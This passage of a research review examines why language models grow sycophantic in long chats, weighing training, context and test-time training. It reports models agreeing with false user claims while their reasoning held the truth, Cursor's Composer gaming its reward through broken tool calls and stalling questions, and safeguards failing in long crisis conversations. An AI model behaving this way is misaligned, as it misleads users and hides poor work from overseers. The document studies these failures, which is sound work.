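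This is the clearest sign in the study that pleasing the user matters. But the models may have read some of the wishes as instructions, since one was worded "Please let it be", followed by the option the user hoped for. A system message telling Llama to check claims before agreeing cut its deference to wishes to 4.3%, but its deference to opinions only to 21.8%. Deference to wishes was also easier to reduce in Qwen, which suggests that the two kinds of deference have partly different causes. Removing the 1,000 weights reduced both.

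Emotional pressure has a strong effect in longer conversations too. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who held a false belief and argued for it for up to 25 turns. On factual questions, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the false belief, or failed to correct it at the outset, in 25% of conversations by turn 5 and 65% by turn 25. A judge rated how firmly each reply held to the truth. On these questions, firmness fell in 80.3% of turns when the user said the exchange made them feel stupid or dismissed, compared with 38.6% of turns when the user cited a trusted source.

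This reverses the order found in the multiple-choice tests. Part of the reason may be that the simulated user cited vague sources, such as a documentary, and that a gentler reply to a hurt person can count as less firm. The simulated user also chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to hurt feelings when the model was already conceding. Few real chats are like these. *FIGS* (2026), a later test that scores empathy separately from unwarranted agreement, describes the simulated chats as near-continuous cross-examination.

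The models' written reasoning is harder to reconcile with the explanation that they give in because they over-weight evidence. When a model gave in, its reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. DeepSeek V4 Pro had not revised its view when it agreed with a user who insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, which the reply left out. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found a different pattern in an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. Of the sentences that tipped it towards a sycophantic answer, 41% gave a plausible but false justification, and only 6% put validating the user above being correct.

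Models sometimes say what the user wants to hear while their reasoning still has the right answer. This accommodation doesn't show that approval accumulates as a reward over the chat. Tang and colleagues' simulated user never conceded, and each conversation ended as soon as the model gave in, so the model never received praise for a reply and had no successes to repeat. The simulated user was the one that adapted its approach, and doing so helped it. When the researchers replaced it with fixed scripts, the share of conversations in which DeepSeek had given in by turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%.

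There is little direct evidence on praise. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), ChatGPT improved its answers more when people encouraged it to feel proud of those answers than when they kept a neutral tone, with average improvement scores of 3.70 and 2.84. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), neither a frustrated voice nor frustrated wording detectably changed the length of replies or the use of soothing phrases. Neither result shows whether a model repeats the particular thing a user praised.

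### What two weeks of real history do

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with conversation histories from real users. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI model. Each student had one continuous conversation, and these averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

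The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with or without one of these histories in the context. They had adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as "agreement sycophancy" if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. For comparison, they tried short memory profiles distilled from each history, and unrelated conversations as long as the histories. The table gives changes in percentage points for three of the models.

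| Model | Rate with no context | Unrelated conversations | User's history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No clear change |

Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 36% without context. It rose by 2 percentage points with the history and by 33 with the profile. GPT 5.1's rate showed no clear change with either.

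For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, the real histories made little more difference to agreement than unrelated text did. If users' reactions had been training the models in context, the real histories should have raised agreement much more. Llama showed a larger gap, but it produced gibberish with 38% of the histories and 55% of the unrelated conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

The profiles usually had the largest effect, although a short profile presumably leaves out most of the user's turn-by-turn reactions. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of the increase. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found more sycophancy with memory systems than with the plain chat history, and traced a substantial part of the increase to the step that extracts memories from the conversation. Information about the user therefore seems to matter more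 than a record of their approval, though that information would also help a model that was trying to win approval.

Jain and colleagues also measured "perspective sycophancy", which is excessive mirroring of the user's point of view. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Having the history in the context raised the ratings only when the model could infer the student's views accurately, and then by up to about half a point. This is consistent with the model tailoring its answers to what it has inferred about the user, which doesn't require any earlier praise.

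These histories were poorly suited to detecting a reward effect because they consisted largely of everyday requests for help with writing, coursework and practical problems, and the study did not compare warm users with cold ones. The advice task also has a weakness, because the researchers shortened and softened the Reddit posts. In one, the poster asks whether it was wrong to refuse to watch *The Sound of Music* with a friend's family, and a reader could honestly answer no.

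### Separating approval from evidence

The private-grader test covers a narrow part of what people complain about. It used factual questions with single-letter answers, whereas the chats that worry people involve flattery, romance and long emotional conversations. Removing the sycophancy weights had no consistent effect on flattery. The rate of overly positive feedback on users' work went from 49.4% to 49.9% for Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% for Qwen. A finding about factual deference may therefore not apply to praise.

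A better test would vary approval and evidence separately over many turns. Researchers could script a 40-turn conversation in which the user makes a small mistake in every message. The assistant agrees with 20 of the mistakes and corrects the other 20. In one version the user thanks the assistant each time it agrees and is curt each time it corrects. In the other the thanks follow the corrections. The claims, the assistant's replies and the number of thanks are the same in both versions. The user then makes a new false claim, and the researchers sample many replies from the frozen model:

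approval effect = P(agree | thanks followed agreement) − P(agree | thanks followed correction)

Copying can't produce a difference between the two versions, because both transcripts contain the same replies. Giving too much weight to the user's claims can't produce one either. The researchers would have to make sure the thanks contained no new information about the facts. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures deference to users, already screens its prompts in this way. In half the conversations, the user could also cite a textbook for the final claim. If agreement were 70% in the first version and 50% in the second, and the citation added 25 points to both, approval and evidence would each have a separate effect.

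The assistant's replies should stay visible to the model, because the user's reaction may have little effect without them. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), repeated negative feedback made a model express much more frustration when it could read its own failed answers than when the researchers had blanked them out.

Testing whether a model explores, meaning that it tries different kinds of reply to find out what the user likes, requires live conversations rather than scripted transcripts. One simulated user would have a hidden preference, for instance for replies that open with a personal story, and would thank the model when a reply matched it. As a control, a second simulated user would thank the model at the same turns whatever it wrote. Halfway through, the first user's preference would change without warning. A model that uses approval as a score should drift towards stories with the first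 user only, vary its replies when the thanks stop, and settle on the new preference. Some of this would be good service, since people want an assistant to notice what they like, but it would be harmful if the hidden preference were for agreement with false claims.

Researchers could look inside the model at the same time. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is working. They found it using guessing games in which a user answers each attempt with +1 or −1. Strengthening the pattern made the model persist with an approach to a maths problem, and weakening it made the model backtrack more. However, another model had scripted the games, and the instructions were to work out a hidden rule from the feedback, so the result doesn't show that ordinary thanks strengthen the pattern. A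 simple first test would be to measure the pattern just after a user says "that's exactly what I needed".

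## Which claims about over-optimisation hold for long chats

Whether a frozen model treats a user's thanks as a score is unsettled, but people make much firmer claims about what chatbots optimise. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Which score does the claim refer to? "Approval" might mean a thumbs-up, a reward model's prediction of one, or the share of users who come back next week.
2. Who computes the score, and when?
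3. What changes in response to it: the weights, the choice among several replies, the text in the context, or nothing?
4. Would a fresh copy of the model, given the same transcript, act alike? If so, the chat has left no trace on the model beyond the transcript.

A claim of over-optimisation needs an answer to each of the first three questions, and evidence that real quality fell as the score rose. People most often skip the third question. Suppose a researcher runs a reward model over a finished 200-turn chat and finds that the scores climb steadily. Those scores describe the replies, but they can't have influenced any of them, because nobody computed the scores during the chat.

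### "Trained to be overly enthusiastic"

Jared Moore, who led the study of harmed users' chat logs, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) that "Chatbots are trained to be overly enthusiastic". The claim is that training on people's approval made a model flattering and that the flattery shows in long chats. During training, the developer scores the model's replies using people's ratings, or a reward model's estimate of them, and the weights θ change in response. A fresh copy of the model would flatter in the same way because it has the same θ.

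This claim applies the over-optimisation account soundly, since it doesn't require anything to be optimised while the user talks. It could still be false of a given model. Testing it requires comparing checkpoints from before and after the training that supposedly caused the damage, because chat logs don't show how a chatbot came to write the way it did.

According to the forum post *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, the problem "basically boils down to RLHF". Three studies from 2026 that are relevant to this claim reach conflicting conclusions.

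Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of training. After pre-training, the models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to imitate example replies, and then training on preferences. On three tests of sycophancy, they scored about as high after fine-tuning as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% after fine-tuning to 81.8% after preference training, and then to 93.5% after a further stage of reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify.

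*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also examines OLMo 3 and reports that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubles during preference training. The two results must come from different measures, because OLMo 3 already scored between 60.5% and 83.9% after fine-tuning in Yang and colleagues' tests, and scores that high cannot double.

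The second study also found a cause of sycophancy that has little to do with people liking flattery. Its researchers trained 15 models on pairs of replies, in which one teacher model wrote the preferred reply and another wrote the rejected one. The more sycophantic the first teacher was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became. As the title indicates, this happens even with neutral data. If the first teacher gives in to users twice as often as the second, training on these pairs can pass on that habit even if no rater ever rewarded flattery.

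*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to resolve some of the conflict. The study tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. After pre-training alone, every base model shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt endorsed, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later checkpoint gave up its answer more often than its base model did. Deference to a claim therefore seems to come from pre-training, while later training seems to make models back down more often when challenged.

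Their method also guards against a mistake in comparing checkpoints. A model changes its answer only if the user's push exceeds its original answer's lead, with both measured in log-odds. Suppose that before some stage of training the lead is 2 and the push is 2.5, so the model gives in. Afterwards the lead is 4 and the push is 3.5, so the model keeps its answer. Someone who only counted changed answers might conclude that training had made the model less susceptible to pressure, although the user now moves it further than before.

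So "it boils down to RLHF" is too simple for these models. But they have at most about eight billion parameters, and none of the three studies tested training on live users' ratings, which OpenAI suspected of contributing to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Imitating example replies could also indirectly teach a model to seek approval, if chat models trained on preferences wrote the examples.

None of these tests involves a long chat either, so the second half of the claim needs its own evidence. Researchers could give the same long transcripts to the checkpoints from before and after preference training. Suppose the earlier checkpoint agrees with the migraine claim 20% of the time in a fresh chat and 60% after twenty warm turns, while the later one agrees 30% and 80% of the time. Training would then have added 10 percentage points in fresh chats and 20 in long ones. Even without that training, the twenty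 turns would have raised agreement by 40 points.

### "Safety training may degrade"

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

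The problem is real, but OpenAI's wording is loose. Safety training changed the weights θ before the chat began, and θ is the same at the thousandth message as at the first. If the user sends the same message in a fresh chat with memory off, the model should suggest the hotline again. If the training had degraded, the suggestion would be missing there too, and for everyone else using the same weights. The first half of OpenAI's sentence, that safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, is more accurate.

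The trained weights stay fixed during a long chat, but the text they process changes. By turn 200, the conversation may resemble few of those covered in safety training, the instructions at the top may have lost influence, and the model may be continuing patterns from its own earlier replies. Its assumptions about the user can also shift. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which models stated their assumptions about a simulated, suggestible user over 20 turns. Every model tested increasingly assumed that the user wanted emotional support, companionship and a sense of belonging. A model may answer a message differently if it interprets it as a plea for comfort rather than a factual question. Because the models were describing themselves, the experiment can't establish that these assumptions caused their replies.

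Anthropic has run a version of the fresh-copy test on this problem. It took real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and had newer models write the next reply. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. But Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time to single messages that clearly signalled risk and had no history. The two sets of messages differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the history alone. Still, the same weights produced both figures, and the copy that scored 36% had not taken part in the conversations it was continuing.

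Results were worse in a similar test for sycophancy, where Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these older conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Anthropic attributes the difference between the models partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback in training.

ChatGPT can switch between frozen models in the middle of a chat, so different weights may produce different replies. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Anyone replaying such a chat would need to know which model wrote each reply.

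### "To seduce more screen time"

The psychiatrist Allen Frances writes in *Why Do Chatbots Make So Many Mistakes?* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) that chatbots "parrot and patronize users to seduce more screen time". Read literally, this means that a chatbot works to maximise each user's screen time during the conversation. But in a plain chat the model doesn't receive a running total of minutes, and no part of the system changes the replies to increase one. The claim conflates what a company wants, what it trains the model on, how it chooses which version to release, and what the released model does.

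OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. DT Next reports that Andrea Vallone, then a safety research lead at OpenAI, similarly said the company optimises for retention and not engagement. A user who returns every day for a long, flattering chat would count as a success by the retention measure.

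An aim can shape a model's weights without being part of any training reward. The Decoder, summarising New York Times reporting, says that OpenAI compared candidate versions for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and that one labelled "HH" internally became the favourite because users came back more often. This is selection, as in best-of-n, but among whole models scored by how often users return. If flattery brings people back, this process favours a flattering model, even if its training never rewarded engagement. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, opens with the image of a company turning a dial on its product. The image fits because people at the company make the change before the user starts typing.

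ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks were full of urgent threats and new missions, which worked like cliffhangers. Moore told the New York Times that chatbots may have learned such devices from thrillers and film scripts in their training text. According to the article, they could also result from optimising ChatGPT for engagement. Counting cliffhangers in replies from versions before and after such optimisation would help to decide between these explanations, but outsiders can't do this.

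Frances can defend the claim that the company chose a model partly because users kept returning to it, and that the model flatters. To claim that the model itself is maximising engagement, she would have to show that it has learned engagement as a goal. Researchers could test this by adapting the method that Højmark and colleagues used for graders. One copy of the model would learn from documents that its developer values long conversations, and another that its developer values short ones. The researchers would then check whether the first copy tried harder to keep people talking. Even a positive result would be evidence only that the model acts on what it believes its developer wants, not that it values long chats for their own sake.

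### More over-optimised with each turn

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read part of the Brooks transcript, told the New York Times that the longer an interaction gets, "the more likely it is to kind of go off the rails". This is a reasonable statement about risk, but Nicholls and colleagues found that some models became more careful as the same transcript accumulated.

Toner's remark does not support the claim that a model becomes more over-optimised with each turn. An ordinary chat has no agreed score to optimise, since researchers have yet to show that the user's approval works as one. The claim is closer to true when someone repeatedly asks a model to mark and rewrite the same letter, although this over-optimises the letter rather than the model.

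Frances also describes chatbots "rewriting and overriding aspects of their code they did not like", but gives no example. A model in a plain chat cannot do this because it can only produce text, and its character depends more on its weights than on code it could edit. What it writes becomes part of its later context, and an agent with file access could edit its own instructions, but restoring the old text would undo the effect.

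### Cursor's training loop

Some products do train on their users' reactions, and quickly. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, describes its process in a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is the company's coding model. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
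2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. A training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, and if it shows no significant regressions, Cursor releases it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because the training works best on replies from the model it is changing. Reactions to an older model's replies may concern things the current one would no longer write, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on them raises the risk of over-optimising a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a test with users of Composer 1.5, the process increased the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

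It also produced reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid calls, so they never earned a negative reward. Composer began to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training can produce this behaviour without any insight on the model's part, although the post describes it as something the model "figured out". Suppose that on some hard task Composer makes a genuine attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. Each failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely if they are never penalised. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

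In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A good assistant sometimes does that, but nothing in the reward kept the habit from growing, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

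Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is riskier in this kind of training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when the work isn't done. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition failed in both hacks, which exploited a gap between what users wanted and what the software recorded. User feedback is also a better check on programming than on conversation, because code that doesn't work will eventually annoy the person who asked for it, while a flattered user may stay pleased for weeks.

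Users' reactions do change Composer, and it can be over-optimised on them, but the learning happens between checkpoints. If a programmer rejects three edits in a row, the same frozen weights produce the fourth, with the three rejections in the context. Those rejections can affect only the weights of a later checkpoint, where they are mixed with other users' reactions. A session that runs past a release might switch to the new weights partway through, and a fresh copy of the earlier checkpoint would then no longer be the right comparison.

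### Test-time training

A few experimental systems change their weights while processing a single input, which researchers call test-time training. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built one to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. An ordinary model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Theirs compares each new token with only the last 8,000 or so and stores useful information from older text in its weights.

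The model reads the text in batches of about 1,000 tokens. At each position it predicts the next token, and then the actual token x_t shows how good the prediction was. The loss is

ℓ_t = −log p(x_t)

which is small when the model gave the actual token a high probability. At the end of the batch, the system averages the gradients of these losses and takes one step to reduce them:

W_i = W_(i−1) − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_(i−1))

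Here W_i is the set of adjustable weights after batch i, b is the number of tokens in a batch and η is the step size. The next batch starts with the new weights. Only some of the weights in the last quarter of the model's blocks can change. Those blocks also contain a second set of weights that stays fixed, which protects what the model learned in pre-training. When the model writes a reply, it also trains on its own words once they fill a batch.

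Developers first train the starting weights W_0 so that the model will predict well after such updates. They simulate the updates on training texts and adjust W_0 to reduce the loss that remains, so this training also optimises for text prediction.

Test-time training doesn't amount to pleasing the user, because it pushes the weights along the gradient of log p for every token, regardless of how the user reacts. Training on rewards multiplies this gradient by r − r̄, a reply's reward minus the average, which makes replies that score below average less probable. Test-time training acts as if that factor were always 1. Suppose the assistant has just agreed with the migraine claim, and the model gives the user's next word a 50% chance of being "Thanks" and a 10% chance of being "Wrong". The loss is 0.69 for "Thanks" and 2.30 for "Wrong", but either way the update makes both the user's word and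 the assistant's agreeing reply more probable.

Such a model could still become more agreeable over a long chat, because it learns to predict its own agreeing replies. It would be copying them through its weights instead of through attention. A fresh copy that started from W_0 and read the whole transcript in the same batches would go through the same updates and should behave the same way. The fourth question therefore can't reveal this kind of weight change, so the third is needed too.

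*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to an existing model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by letting one matrix in some of its blocks change as it processes text. The training target is again upcoming text. These are research models of a few billion parameters, and the method can lose details. According to *Learning Long Context at Inference*, Tandon and colleagues' model found a short string hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with ordinary attention. A system that loses this much detail might also lose a single worrying remark from early in a chat.

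The claims that fail for ordinary chatbots could hold for a model whose weights change during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that updates its weights based on users' satisfaction while in service. Many users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant learns to refuse less, and its earlier safety tests no longer describe its behaviour. A system that updated its weights within a single conversation, using that user's approval as the score, could become more over-optimised with each turn.

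### Choosing a remedy

| Diagnosis | What to change | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training or the choice of release favoured flattery | The reward, the example replies or the release test | Compare checkpoints on the same transcripts |
| Good habits from short chats don't extend to long ones | Training, by adding long conversations | Test the same request at several depths |
| The transcript or stored notes pull replies off course | The context | Repeat the last message without the old text |
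| A judge, test or rating steers repeated attempts | The scoring loop | Have an independent judge mark the result |

Changing the training signal is the right remedy for a model that flatters from the first message. OpenAI says it changed how it uses feedback after the GPT-4o episode. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a similar attempt in more detail. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Across all the guidance conversations, the rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic built artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back, had Claude write two replies to each, and used another copy of Claude to grade the replies against its written principles.

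The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it improved in other areas too. Much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new data contributed. The AI grader is also a proxy, so a developer could over-optimise against it. If Yang and colleagues are right about where sycophancy begins, correcting the reward doesn't address its main source. They recommend choosing pre-training and fine-tuning data more carefully.

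If a model behaves well in short chats and badly in long ones, training on long conversations addresses the gap. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months after its "degrade" statement, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. It gave no matching figure for the earlier model in the text, so the size of the improvement is unclear. But an improvement from further training would be easier to explain if the earlier training had not covered long chats than if the effects of training wore off during each chat.

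Managing the context doesn't require changing the model's weights. A user can start a new chat, although Toner points out that it isn't really fresh if memory is switched on. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* suggests letting users turn personalisation down in long conversations, and designing models that pick out the relevant details from context and memory. Reminders to take a break, which ChatGPT now shows in long sessions, may help the person but leave the transcript unchanged. Routing the chat to another model also leaves the transcript unchanged, and how well it works will depend on how readily the new model departs from what the old one wrote.

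Removing a scoring loop helps only where one exists. A product that uses best-of-n can sample fewer replies, and someone polishing a letter can have a new judge assess it. A company that chooses releases by how often users return can block a launch if the model fails a sycophancy test. A plain chat has no scoring loop, and someone who blames one may overlook the training or the transcript as the cause.

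When the cause of a bad reply is unknown, the easiest first check is to resend the message that prompted it in a new chat with memory off, several times because replies vary. If the bad replies continue, the fault is probably in the model's weights or the product's standing instructions. If they stop, something in the old conversation or the stored notes was triggering them.
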